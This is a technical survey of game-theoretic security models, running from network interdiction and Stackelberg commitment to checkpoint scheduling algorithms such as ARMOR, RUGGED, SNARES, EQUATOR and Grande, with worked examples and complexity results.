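Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, studied the same kind of contest on a large scale. Their evader travels between two points of a network, and an inspector sets up a checkpoint on one arc, such as a stretch of road or river. If the evader uses the inspected arc k, the inspector detects the evader with known probability d_k. The model represents American and allied efforts to stop drugs and the chemicals for making them in Latin America and the Caribbean. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but Washburn and Wood showed that standard methods for network flows find optimal strategies in polynomial time.

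This works because, with a single checkpoint, the payoff depends only on the probability y_k that the evader uses each arc k. A checkpoint on arc k succeeds with probability d_k × y_k, so the evader needs y_k ≤ v/d_k on every arc to keep the risk at or below v wherever the inspector places the checkpoint. Dividing by v gives a flow of size 1/v through a network whose arcs have capacity 1/d_k. The smallest achievable risk is therefore 1 divided by the maximum flow. The inspector should choose among the arcs of the minimum cut, the set with the smallest total capacity that blocks every route, picking each arc with probability proportional to its capacity.

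Suppose a river has three bridges, and a checkpoint detects the evader half the time on two of them and a quarter of the time on the third. The capacities are 2, 2 and 4, so the maximum flow is 8 and the evader's chance of being detected is 1/8. The inspector visits the third bridge half the time, although a checkpoint is least likely to detect the evader there, because the evader would otherwise use it more.

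Washburn and Wood also solved versions with several inspectors or evaders and with unknown origins and destinations. When several checkpoints can lie on the same path and the defender needs to catch the evader only once, the probability of detection is no longer a sum over arcs. This is the main difficulty in later network games.

### Committing to a mixed strategy

Outside zero-sum games, revealing a mixed strategy can be an advantage, as Korzhyk and colleagues show with a two-by-two game in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row:

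| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player picks top, which gives 1 more than bottom against either column. The column player anticipates this and picks left, so the row player gets 1. If the row player instead commits first to playing top with probability 49% and bottom with probability 51%, right becomes the column player's better reply, and the row player's expected payoff is 2.49. This payoff approaches 2.5 as the probability of top rises towards 50%, and equals 2.5 at an even split if the column player breaks the tie in the row player's favour.

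In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a fast way to compute the best commitment. For each possible reply by the follower, a linear program finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make this reply optimal for the follower. The leader then picks the solution with the highest payoff. In the two-by-two game, let p be the probability of top. Left is an optimal reply if p is at least 1/2. It gives the leader a payoff of p, so the best choice in this range is p = 1, with a payoff of 1. Right is an optimal reply if p is at most 1/2. It gives the leader 2 + p, so the best choice in this range is p = 1/2, with a payoff of 2.5.

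Computing Nash equilibria is harder. Finding even one in a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Finding the best equilibrium for one of the players is NP-hard. The leader also never does worse by committing than in a Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its strategy from that equilibrium.

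### Airport police and air marshals

Since August 2007, the police at Los Angeles airport have used a program called ARMOR to randomise checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, describe how ARMOR combines a Stackelberg solver with an interface that lets staff adjust or override the schedule. The solver, DOBSS, can handle cases where the police don't know which of several types of attacker they face.

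The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, had a much larger scheduling problem. American airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and more than 2,000 international flights a day, far too many for a program that lists every possible assignment of officers to flights. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues built a scheduling assistant for the service, described in *IRIS* (2009), and Kiekintveld and colleagues developed a compact model for problems of this size.

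In their model, the attacker picks one target t from a list. Both payoffs depend only on which target it is and whether a monitor covers it. Let U_d(t) and U_a(t) be the payoffs of the defender and the attacker when the target is uncovered. Coverage raises the defender's payoff by a stake Δ_d(t) and lowers the attacker's by a stake Δ_a(t), and both stakes are positive. If the defender covers t with probability x_t, an attack on t gives

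- the defender U_d(t) + x_t × Δ_d(t), and
- the attacker U_a(t) − x_t × Δ_a(t).

This security game is additive, meaning that against fixed attack probabilities, the defender's payoff is a constant plus a weighted sum of the coverage probabilities x_t. The defender can therefore optimise these probabilities directly, without considering which mix of whole placements produces them. With 100 targets and 10 monitors, this reduces the number of variables from 17 trillion to 100.

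Conitzer and Sandholm's method then becomes one small linear program per target. For a target s, with k identical monitors that can each cover any one target, the program is to

maximise U_d(s) + x_s × Δ_d(s)

subject to U_a(t) − x_t × Δ_a(t) ≤ U_a(s) − x_s × Δ_a(s) for every target t, with every x_t between 0 and 1 and a sum of at most k.

The first constraint makes s an optimal choice for the attacker. Take two terminals and one dog team, with the following payoffs:

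| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal 1 | 5 | −20 | −10 | 30 |
| Terminal 2 | 2 | −4 | −10 | 10 |

The first program assumes an attack on terminal 1. Coverage there can rise to 2/3 before the attacker switches to terminal 2, so the defender's payoff is −20 + 25 × 2/3 = −3.33. The second program assumes an attack on terminal 2. The attacker chooses that terminal only if coverage of terminal 1 is at least 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for terminal 2 and gives the defender −4 + 6 × 1/3 = −2. Both programs give the same coverage, but the defender prefers the attack on terminal 2. Moving slightly more coverage to terminal 1 makes the attacker prefer terminal 2 as well.

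The police still need actual assignments for each day. If two dog teams should cover each of three terminals with probability 2/3, they can leave each terminal uncovered on a third of the days. In *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) solved the general case, in which each monitor can cover only certain targets. They write the probabilities in a table with a row for each monitor and a column for each target, whose rows and columns each add up to at most 1. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that any such table is a weighted average of tables that contain only zeros and ones and obey the same limits. Each of these tables is an assignment for one day, and its weight is the probability of using it. A known algorithm finds the assignments and their weights in polynomial time.

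### When one monitor covers several targets

An air marshal who flies out on one flight and back on another covers two targets. When monitors cover more than one target each, no real schedule may be able to achieve coverage probabilities that look feasible. In one of Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr's counterexamples, four targets form the corners of a square. One monitor can cover the top or bottom pair, and another can cover either diagonal pair. If each monitor chooses between its two pairs with equal probability, the probabilities at each corner add up to 1, which would suggest that all four targets are always covered. But every horizontal pair shares a corner with every diagonal pair, so the two monitors never cover more than three targets at once.

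Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr found another fast method for identical monitors that cover at most two targets each. It solves the large linear program over whole assignments through its dual, an equivalent program with few variables and one constraint per assignment. The algorithm starts by solving the dual with only a few of its constraints, then looks for a constraint that the solution violates. Finding one amounts to choosing pairs with the largest total weight, which a modified matching algorithm does quickly.

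Slightly more general problems are NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. Examples include games where monitors differ in the pairs of targets they can cover, as air marshals in different cities do, and games where identical monitors cover three targets each. The proof for three targets uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of the given triples contain every element of a set exactly once. Each element becomes a target, each triple becomes an option for a monitor, and the defender gets one monitor for every three elements. The defender can then catch every attack with certainty only if an exact cover exists.

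### Equilibrium computation and best responses

These results are all consistent with Xu's 2016 theorem that a zero-sum equilibrium can be computed quickly if and only if the defender's best response can. Xu fixes the set of permitted placements and allows any payoffs of the additive form. He also proves the same equivalence for the Stackelberg equilibrium and for the Nash equilibria that are best and worst for the defender.

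One direction of the proof involves computing best responses repeatedly. The small example fits the model if each route is a target and each site is a position that covers two targets. At first, the program contains only placement a. The attacker can avoid it by taking R4, so the defender's best response is b. With a and b in the program, the attacker can reduce the risk of being caught to 1/2 by choosing evenly between R2 and R3. The best response is now c, which catches every attack. With all three sites in the program, the attacker switches to R1 and R4, no placement catches more than half of the attacks, and the procedure stops. In a large game, polynomially many best responses are enough if the program is solved with the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs with too many constraints to list. The defender never needs to mix more than n + 1 placements for n targets.

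The converse, which is more surprising, uses a game solver to test whether given coverage probabilities are achievable. Suppose the defender wants to cover each target t with probability at least x_t, where every x_t is positive. Construct a game that pays the defender 1/x_t for catching an attack on t and nothing for missing it. A mixed strategy that covers t with probability z_t earns z_t/x_t on average when t is attacked, so the value of the game is at least 1 exactly when the desired coverage is achievable. In the small example, requiring a probability of 0.5 on every route gives a value of 1, so that coverage is achievable, but requiring 0.6 gives a value of 0.83, so that coverage is not. A theorem by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver turns a fast test of this kind into a fast algorithm for maximising any weighted sum of coverage probabilities, which is the defender's best-response problem.

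Checking whether an equilibrium is easy to compute thus becomes a matter of recognising a standard optimisation problem:

| What the monitors can do | Best-response problem | Exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Each covers any one target | Pick the k largest weights | Fast |
| Each covers one target from its own list | Weighted matching | Fast |
| Patrol boats move between points over time | Minimum-cost flow | Fast |
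| Each covers any permitted pair of targets | Weighted 2-cover | Fast |
| Each covers any permitted group of three or more | Maximum coverage | NP-hard |
| Several screening tools must jointly check a passenger | Packing | NP-hard |

The theorem requires the solver to handle every payoff of the additive form, but particular payoffs can be much easier to solve. Xu gives the example of a network in which each pair of towns has a road between them. Every road is an equally valuable target, and a guard in a town covers all roads that meet there. By symmetry, the defender's optimal strategy is to post the k guards in randomly chosen towns. Computing the best response to an arbitrary mix of attacks is still NP-hard.

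The theorem has two limits when applied to monitoring. Treating every route as a target restores the additive form, but a large network may have exponentially many routes. The theorem also concerns exact solutions, and for maximum coverage the defender has only approximations, such as the greedy algorithm, which guarantees at least 63% of the optimal coverage. An oracle that can get arbitrarily close to the best response yields an approximate zero-sum equilibrium, but Xu left open whether the converse holds and what weaker approximations achieve.

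### If the attacker may not be watching

Korzhyk and colleagues found that in many security games the defender needs no strategy other than the Stackelberg one, even if the attacker cannot watch the defender, as with plain-clothes metro inspectors.

Their proof constructs a zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoffs stay the same and the defender's are their exact opposites. If the attacker hits each target t with probability y_t, the defender prefers coverage x to coverage x′ in the original game when

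Σ_t y_t × (x_t − x′_t) × Δ_d(t) > 0.

The zero-sum game replaces Δ_d(t) with Δ_a(t). Multiplying each attack probability y_t by Δ_d(t)/Δ_a(t), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, cancels this change, so the defender ranks coverages the same way in both games. The attacker's new strategy remains a best response because it uses the same targets as before. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game with the same defender strategy.

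In a Nash equilibrium, the defender minimises the highest payoff the attacker can get, whatever the defender's own payoffs are. The two sides also don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play, because any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker.

The Stackelberg strategy also holds the attacker to the minimum payoff if a monitor that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. Suppose a commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum. The defender could switch to a strategy that achieves the minimum, then remove just enough coverage from the targets that attracted the attacker under the old commitment to make them the most attractive again. These targets would still have more coverage than before, so the defender would be better off, and the old commitment was not optimal. Dog teams at an airport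 meet the condition because each covers one terminal, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete tours.

The defender's strategy can be the same in the Stackelberg and Nash models even when the payoff differs. In the example with two terminals, the defender covers them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 in both models. If the attacker sees these probabilities, the defender can steer the attack to terminal 2, for a defender payoff of −2. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker hits terminal 1 with probability 6/31, and the defender's payoff is −2.26. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can safely use the Stackelberg strategy but may not get the Stackelberg payoff.

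If a monitor must cover its whole group, the strategies can differ a lot. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single monitor covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the attacker never wants 3 or 4:

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

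A defender who commits to a strategy should cover the first pair only half of the time. The attacker is then indifferent between targets 1 and 2 and breaks the tie by choosing target 1, which gives the defender 9.5. If the attacker cannot see the strategy, the defender gains nothing by placing the monitor on targets 3 and 4, so the defender always covers the first pair. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

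Such cases seem to be rare. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many settings. When the attacker could hit one target, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and in none when the defender had many groups to choose from. Failures were much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, even if each monitor covered a single target. The defender may then want to protect a target purely to keep the attacker away from it, which works only if the attacker can see the protection. In one example with two simultaneous attacks, the defender gets −5 by committing and −12.5 in the only Nash equilibrium. Defenders may not know whether the attacker can see their strategy, so *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr) makes the probability that the attacker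 sees it part of the game.

The two-by-two game with top and bottom is not a security game, so it does not contradict these results. When the column player picks left, both players prefer top to bottom, whereas coverage in a security game always helps one side and hurts the other.

### When costs and stakes differ

In real conflicts, the two sides also pay different costs. Let g(S, t) be the chance that placement S catches an attack on t. Suppose a catch is worth α to the defender and costs the attacker β, the defender pays C(S) for the placement, and the attacker pays K(t) for the attack. The payoffs are

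- α × g(S, t) − C(S) for the defender, and
- −β × g(S, t) − K(t) for the attacker.

This looks far from zero-sum, but its Nash equilibria are those of a zero-sum game. A player's best responses do not change if all of that player's payoffs are divided by the same positive number, or if they gain a term that depends only on the other player's action. Divide the defender's payoff by α and add K(t)/β. The result is

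w(S, t) = g(S, t) − C(S)/α + K(t)/β.

Dividing the attacker's payoff by β and adding C(S)/α gives −w(S, t). The best responses and Nash equilibria are therefore the same as in the zero-sum game with payoff w. This holds for any g, so it also applies to networks where several monitors overlap.

The detours in the small example, which reduce the attacker's payoff by 0.3 on R1 and R4, are a case of this. The defender maximises the smallest value of w over the four routes, where w is p_a + 0.3 on R1, p_a + p_c on R2, p_b + p_c on R3 and p_b + 0.3 on R4. All four values equal 0.65 under the earlier equilibrium strategy, in which p_a and p_b are 0.35 and p_c is 0.30.

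The equivalence does not extend to commitment if the attacker has costs of this kind, which is why committing raised the catch rate in the detour example. The term K(t)/β makes no difference to a defender who takes the attack as given. But a defender who moves first can influence which attack takes place, and the defender's real payoff does not include that term.

If only the defender has costs, the defender gains nothing by committing first. The attacker chooses the target where the chance of being caught is lowest. For any mixed strategy, the defender's payoff is α times this lowest chance minus the expected cost, however the attacker breaks ties. Maximising this payoff is the same as solving the zero-sum game, so the defender's strategies and payoff are the same in both models.

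Suppose a catch is worth 1 and watching a costs 0.2, while watching b or c is free. The coin toss between a and b remains optimal and is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, with or without commitment. In the Nash equilibrium, only the attacker adjusts, taking R1 with probability 0.6 and R4 with probability 0.4. The probability of a catch is then 0.2 higher at a than at b, which exactly offsets the cost of watching a.

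All of this assumes that the ratio of the two stakes is the same for every target. Korzhyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three targets and one guard. Catching the attacker raises the defender's payoff by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the target, but always lowers the attacker's by 1. The counterexample relies on a test by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, under which a game has the required structure only if, for some positive u and v, u times the defender's payoff plus v times the attacker's splits into one part that depends only on the defender's action and another that depends only on the attacker's. If the sum split this way, moving the guard from target 2 to target 1 would change it by the same amount whichever target the attacker chose. The change is u − v for an attack on target 1, v − 2u for target 2 and 0 for target 3. These are equal only if u and v are both 0, so the game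 fails the test.

The defender's Nash strategy still comes from the zero-sum game with opposite payoffs, and it covers each target a third of the time. But the attacker's strategy is no longer the same in the two games. In the zero-sum game, the attacker chooses each target with probability 1/3. In the original game, the defender would respond to this by always guarding target 3, so the attacker has to use probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Commitment also becomes valuable again. The defender gets 6/11 in the Nash equilibrium, and 1 by committing to the same coverage if the attacker breaks the tie by choosing target 3.

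Placement costs make unequal stakes harder to handle, because reweighting the attacker's probabilities rescales the defender's gains from detection but not the costs. Suppose posting the guard costs 0.4. In the original game, the guard is worth about 0.55, so the defender always posts one. In the zero-sum game with the same cost, the guard catches a third of the attacks and is worth 0.33, so the defender posts no guard. The cost would also have to be rescaled by a factor that depends on the attacker's equilibrium strategy, which the defender does not know before solving the game.

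## Monitoring networks against a strategic attacker, 2008 to 2018

The airport model needs only one coverage probability per terminal. On a road network, a checkpoint covers every route that passes it, and several checkpoints may cover the same route. Suppose the defender in the small example watches a and c each on half of the days. R2 is open half of the time if these are the same days, but never if a and c alternate. The site probabilities are the same in both cases but the catch rates differ, so the additive model no longer works. But the defender's payoff still has diminishing returns, and most of the methods below are designed to build a good mixed strategy from that property.

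### Overlapping checkpoints

In the road game of Tsai and colleagues, the defender places k checkpoints on roads. The attacker starts at one of several source nodes and tries to reach a target t. If the attacker gets past the checkpoints, the attacker gains the target's value τ_t and the defender loses the same amount.

A placement gains τ_t over having no checkpoints if at least one checkpoint lies on the attacker's path to t. Additional checkpoints on that path add nothing. *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) proves that this gain is monotone and submodular for each path and for any fixed mix of paths. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection therefore applies.

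Tsai and colleagues' own algorithm, RANGER, estimated the chance of a catch by adding up the coverage probabilities of the roads along a path. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, showed that this can go arbitrarily wrong. In their example, three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, a single road continues from there to a target worth H, and the defender has two checkpoints. For H = 100, RANGER covers each parallel road with probability 0.502 and the last road with probability 0.493. It adds these up to a catch rate of 99.5% for the valuable target and expects to lose 0.50. But the two checkpoints sometimes lie on the same path, where the second is wasted. The real catch rate is at most 83%, and the loss is at least 16.9. A defender who always guards the last road and picks one of the other three at random loses at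 most 0.67. (For H = 2, the paper puts RANGER's loss at 0.8 or more, but its own general formula gives 0.53.)

### One placement for every attack

Some monitors, such as fixed cameras, cannot move from day to day. The defender then wants a single placement that does well against the worst attack, so a placement's value is its minimum payoff over all routes.

This minimum need not be submodular. If one attack can be caught only at a and another only at b, either site alone guarantees 0, but the two together guarantee 1. Adding b therefore raises the minimum by 0 when there are no other monitors, but by 1 once a is in place. R1 and R4 are such a pair in the small example, so no first site improves the result for a greedy algorithm that scores sites by the worst route.

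Andreas Krause, Brendan McMahan, Carlos Guestrin and Anupam Gupta studied this problem in 2008. Wilder cites their result that no fast algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the optimum unless P = NP. Deciding whether k perfect monitors can cover every route on a given list is a form of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The worst-case catch rate is 1 if they can and 0 if they cannot, so even an algorithm that guaranteed 1% of the optimum would distinguish the two cases. The proof depends on allowing any list of routes. If the attacker may instead take any path through a road network, k checkpoints can block every path exactly when the minimum cut contains at most k roads, which is easy to check.

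Krause and his co-authors responded by letting the defender exceed the budget. Their algorithm, SATURATE, tries a payoff level that every route should reach, caps each route's payoff at that level, and adds up the capped payoffs. The sum is submodular, so greedy selection can add sites until every route reaches the level. A search over levels then finds the highest one that greedy selection reaches within the size bound. The result matches the best worst-case value of k sites but may use up to 1 + ln(m) times as many, where m is the largest total payoff of any single site over all routes. If the busiest site watches 100 equally valuable routes, the factor is 5.6. In the small example, every site watches two routes, and SATURATE may start with c and use three monitors when a and b would be enough.

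### Playing against an attacker who learns

A defender who can move the monitors from day to day does not need to exceed the budget. *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* (Krause, Roper and Golovin, 2011) introduced RSense, an algorithm that finds near-optimal mixed strategies whenever detection is submodular for each fixed attack. Wilder describes the approach as a simulated contest in which the attacker follows a no-regret learning rule and the defender responds greedily.

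One such rule gives every route the same weight at first, and after each round lowers the weights of the routes on which the defender did well. The attacker picks routes with probability proportional to weight. Let u(S, r) be the defender's payoff, between 0 and 1, when placement S meets route r. With m routes and T rounds, a suitable version of the rule ensures that the attacker does at most

ε = √(ln m / 2T)

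worse per round than the best single route would have done in hindsight. For 1,000 routes and ε = 0.05, this takes about 1,400 rounds.

Let v be the value of the game, p_t the attacker's mixed strategy in round t, and S_t the defender's greedy answer. Some placement earns at least v against p_t, because otherwise the attacker could hold the defender below v. The greedy placement therefore earns at least (1 − 1/e)v in every round. Since the attacker has low regret, every route r satisfies

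(1/T) Σ_t u(S_t, r) ≥ (1/T) Σ_t u(S_t, p_t) − ε ≥ (1 − 1/e)v − ε.

The left side is the defender's expected payoff on route r when the defender draws one of the placements S_1, …, S_T at random. This mixed strategy therefore guarantees the defender 63% of the game's value, minus a small error, whichever route the attacker takes.

In the small example with one monitor, all three sites tie in the first round. If the defender picks c, the weights of R2 and R3 fall, and a and b become better choices. The defender then alternates between a and b, so its average strategy approaches the optimal one, which picks a or b with equal probability.

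This partly answers the question Xu left open about weaker approximations. For monotone submodular payoffs, an algorithm that always finds a placement with at least 63% of the best-response payoff is enough to secure 63% of the game's value. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP, because it could distinguish two kinds of Feige's coverage problems, which is NP-hard. In those without overlap, some placement covers every point, so the value is 1. In those with heavy overlap, no placement covers more than about 63% of the points, so an attacker who picks points uniformly at random limits the defender to about 63%, even if the defender mixes placements.

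If targets differ in value, the defender's payoffs are losses, and the proof needs payoffs that are not negative. The defender can use M minus the loss, where M is the value of the most valuable target. If L* is the smallest loss that any mixed strategy can guarantee, the method then guarantees a loss of at most

(1 − 1/e)L* + M/e,

plus the learning error. With targets worth 1 and 100 and one guard who can cover either, L* is 0.99 but the bound is 37, so the ratio says little when a good defence would prevent almost all losses.

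The last step of the proof requires a zero-sum game. The learning rule limits how much more the attacker could have gained on another route, but this limits how much more the defender could have lost there only if the game is zero-sum. Converting a game with attack costs into an equivalent zero-sum game preserves the exact equilibria but not the 63% ratio. In the detour example, the equivalent game has a value of 0.65. A defender who watches a, b and c with probabilities 0.12, 0.12 and 0.76 secures 0.42 in that game, which is more than 63% of its value (0.41). But the attacker would take R1 or R4, and the defender would catch 12% of attacks instead of the 50% in equilibrium.

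Costs that enter only the defender's payoff are easier to handle. If distorted greedy replaces greedy in each round, the same averaging guarantees the defender a payoff of (1 − 1/e)q − C − ε, where q is the catch rate that the optimal mixed strategy guarantees and C is that strategy's expected cost.

### Double oracle

The learning method stores a weight for every route, which is impossible on a large road network. The procedure in Xu's proof adds the defender's best responses one at a time. The double-oracle method extends this to both sides, starting with a few placements and routes. It stops when neither side has a better response among all its options, and the current strategies then form an equilibrium of the full game.

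Suppose the small example starts with site a and route R1. The attacker's best response to a is R4 (or R3), and the defender's best response to R4 is b. With a, b, R1 and R4 in the game, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability. No other site catches more than half of the attacks, and no other route is safer for the attacker, so the method stops without adding c, R2 or R3.

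Jain and colleagues used this method in a program called RUGGED, motivated by the checkpoints that the Mumbai police set up after the 2008 attacks. They proved that both best-response problems are NP-hard. The attacker's problem is hard because checkpoints are correlated. If one placement blocks two roads on a path, its probability counts only once, so the risk of a path is not the sum of the risks of its roads.

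The proof encodes a logical formula as a network with one stage for each clause and one for each of the n variables. In a clause stage, the attacker chooses among three roads labelled with the clause's literals (variables or their negations). In a variable stage, the attacker chooses between two roads, one labelled with the variable and the other with its negation. The defender picks one of the 2n literals at random and blocks every road with that label. Every path uses at least n different labels, so the defender catches the attacker with probability at least 1/2. A path where this probability is exactly 1/2 never uses both a variable and its negation, and such a path exists only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

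RUGGED still solved games on real maps, using integer programs to compute the defender's and the attacker's best responses. On a part of southern Mumbai with 252 intersections, where the attacker had at least a trillion paths, it took 17 seconds to place one checkpoint and nine and a half hours to place four. On a smaller part with 45 intersections, RANGER was suboptimal in 90% of trials, and its average loss was 215 higher than RUGGED's, with targets worth 500 on average.

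The 2013 successor, SNARES, first runs a fast heuristic for each side and computes the exact best response only if the heuristic finds no improvement. The defender's heuristic is greedy selection, and the attacker's is a modified shortest-path search. SNARES also starts with placements on the minimum cut around the most valuable target. On random networks with 50 nodes, the two heuristics alone reduced the average run time from 330 seconds to 4.5. The program computed the exact best response in only 1.7% of rounds for the defender and 16% for the attacker. On the 252-node map with four checkpoints, it took 31 seconds.

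Jain and colleagues then ran SNARES on the whole of Mumbai, with 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, two hours for five and 101 seconds for fifteen, so map size alone is a poor guide to how long a problem takes to solve. *Layered Graph Security Games* (2024) also found that target values and network structure often affect run times more than network size does.

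If SNARES used only greedy responses for the defender but exact ones for the attacker, it would guarantee the same bound on losses as the learning method, (1 − 1/e)L* + M/e. With exact responses as a fallback, it reaches the true equilibrium to within a small tolerance. But neither version has a useful upper bound on the number of rounds it needs. Wilder points out that in some games every pure strategy has positive probability in equilibrium, so a double-oracle method has to generate all of them.

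### EQUATOR

Wilder's algorithm, EQUATOR, avoids this worst case by computing an approximate solution. It stores the probability x_i that the defender watches each site i, and for most of the calculation it treats the decisions about different sites as if they were independent.

The expected payoff under independent choices is called the multilinear extension. For a placement payoff f, it is

F(x) = Σ_S f(S) × ∏_{i in S} x_i × ∏_{i not in S} (1 − x_i).

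For a route with perfect monitors, this simplifies to 1 − ∏(1 − x_i), with the product taken over the route's sites. EQUATOR looks for the probabilities that maximise the minimum of this expression over all routes, with target values as multipliers.

A defender who watches each site independently can catch fewer attacks than one who coordinates the monitors. Suppose every attack passes the same n sites. A defender who watches exactly one of them each day, chosen at random, catches every attack. If the defender instead watches each site independently with probability 1/n, the chance of catching an attack is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 63% as n grows. A theorem on the correlation gap shows that the fraction lost is never larger than this limit implies when payoffs are monotone and submodular, so the best independent strategy secures at least 1 − 1/e of the game's value.

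Independence also makes the attacker's problem easy. An attacker escapes detection along a path with probability ∏(1 − x_i), and maximising this product is the same as minimising the sum of −ln(1 − x_i). This is a shortest-path problem, which the algorithm solves once for each target. The NP-hardness proof for the attacker does not apply because it relies on correlated checkpoints.

EQUATOR then raises the probabilities in K small steps, starting near 0, with a version of a method called Frank–Wolfe. At each step it

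1. adds random noise to x many times and finds the worst path for each noisy version,
2. calculates how much each site would improve the defender's payoff on these paths, and averages the results, and
3. raises x_i by 1/K for the k sites with the highest averages.

The noise is necessary because the worst path can change abruptly when x changes slightly. Without it, the algorithm would account for only one of several equally bad paths. In the small example with one monitor, the worst route is always R1 or R4, since R2 and R3 pass a second site. The steps therefore move toward a and b roughly in turn, giving each a probability of about 1/2.

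The defender's payoff on the worst path is concave in any direction that lowers no probability. A step in the direction of the best independent strategy would therefore close at least 1/K of the remaining gap, and the chosen direction does at least as well, apart from sampling error. As in the proof for greedy selection, K steps reach 1 − 1/e of the best independent value.

The last stage, swap rounding, turns the probabilities into a placement of exactly k sites. It starts from the K placements that the earlier steps produced, whose average is x, and merges them one after another. To merge two placements, it repeatedly takes a site found only in the first and a site found only in the second, and randomly chooses one of them to keep in both. The odds depend on how many of the original placements have been merged into each. This does not lower the expected payoff on any path. The defender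 can repeat the rounding every day to draw a new placement.

The two losses multiply, so EQUATOR guarantees (1 − 1/e)² of the value, or about 40%, minus a small error. Wilder gives a second version that keeps many probability vectors and raises the guarantee to 63%. But this version requires computing the attacker's best response to a mixture of independent strategies, which on road networks is the NP-hard problem from the RUGGED proof.

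The road application has a more serious problem. Wilder's version gives the defender τ_t for catching an attack on t and 0 for missing it. Against a fixed attacker, this differs from Tsai and colleagues' payoff only by a constant. But an attacker who minimises the new payoff prefers low-value targets, because the defender gains little by catching an attack on them. With one guard and targets worth 1 and 100, the defender should cover the low-value target with probability 100/101 in the new game, but 1/101 in the original. A defender who used the new game's strategy in the original game would lose 99 on average instead of 0.99.

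The two games agree if all targets have the same value. Otherwise, EQUATOR can use M minus the loss, as the learning method does, and the shortest-path calculation still works. The loss is then guaranteed to be at most 0.4L* + 0.6M, or about 60 in the two-target example.

In the experiments, Wilder compared EQUATOR with SNARES on random networks that resemble road maps, with target values between 0 and 100 and checkpoints on 1% of the roads. Each result is an average over 30 networks:

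| Test | Payoff compared with SNARES | SNARES | EQUATOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes, 3 sources and targets | within 6% | stopped after 10 hours at 250 nodes | solved 1,000 nodes |
| More sources and targets | within 4% | stopped after 10 hours at 5 | under 25 seconds at 20 |

EQUATOR did far better than its 40% guarantee wherever the optimum was known. These figures measure the loss averted, so they do not show how close EQUATOR comes to minimising the remaining loss. Wilder also tested it on advertising budgets with uncertain profits, a problem with the same structure. It came within 8% of a double-oracle method on Yahoo data and solved cases with 1,000 advertising channels in under 40 seconds.

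### Packet inspection with Grande

Researchers working on computer networks also used greedy methods. Vaněk, Yin and colleagues (2012), in *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks*, studied an intruder who controls several machines and sends a malicious packet from each to some target along a fixed path. Node i inspects a share x_i of its traffic f_i. Inspection slows the network, so the total inspected traffic, Σ x_i f_i, must stay within a budget. A packet escapes detection with probability ∏(1 − x_i) over the nodes on its path. The defender loses the target's value if at least one packet gets through.

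Vaněk and colleagues' algorithm, Grande, raises the inspection rates in small steps, such as 1%. Before each step, it computes the attacker's best response to the current rates, then chooses the node where the increase helps the defender most per unit of cost. The attacker also incurs a penalty for detected packets, which makes the game nonzero-sum, but Grande omits this penalty. They state that the defender's payoff is submodular and that Grande achieves at least 63% of the zero-sum optimum.

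The payoff is not submodular if several packets can go to the same target. When two packets pass through separate nodes, the defender catches both with probability x_1 × x_2. The nodes are complements because inspecting all traffic at one gains nothing if the defender inspects none at the other, but saves the target if the defender inspects everything there too.

The 63% bound also fails with a single packet, because the attacker changes targets between steps and Grande is maximising a minimum. Suppose the budget is 1, and every path to ten equally valuable targets passes through a hub with 1 unit of traffic. Each target also has its own node with 0.9 units, most of it from elsewhere. Inspecting everything at the hub would catch every attack. But a step at a target's own node uses 10% less of the budget and helps just as much against the current attack, so Grande divides the whole budget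 among the ten targets' nodes and catches only 11% of attacks.

The attacker's side of the algorithm also has a flaw. Grande assigns machines to targets greedily. Vaněk and colleagues offer a proof that this is optimal, but the proof fails because the machine it reassigns may already have another target. Suppose targets A and B are each worth 1. Machine 1 gets through to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.8, while machine 2 gets through to A with probability 0.85 and never to B. The greedy rule sends machine 1 to A, where machine 2 can add only 0.085, for a total of 0.985. Sending machine 1 to B and machine 2 to A yields 1.65. Greedy assignment does guarantee the attacker at least half of the optimum, by the matroid theorem of Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey, but the defense Grande computes may be designed for a weaker attack than the one the defender faces.

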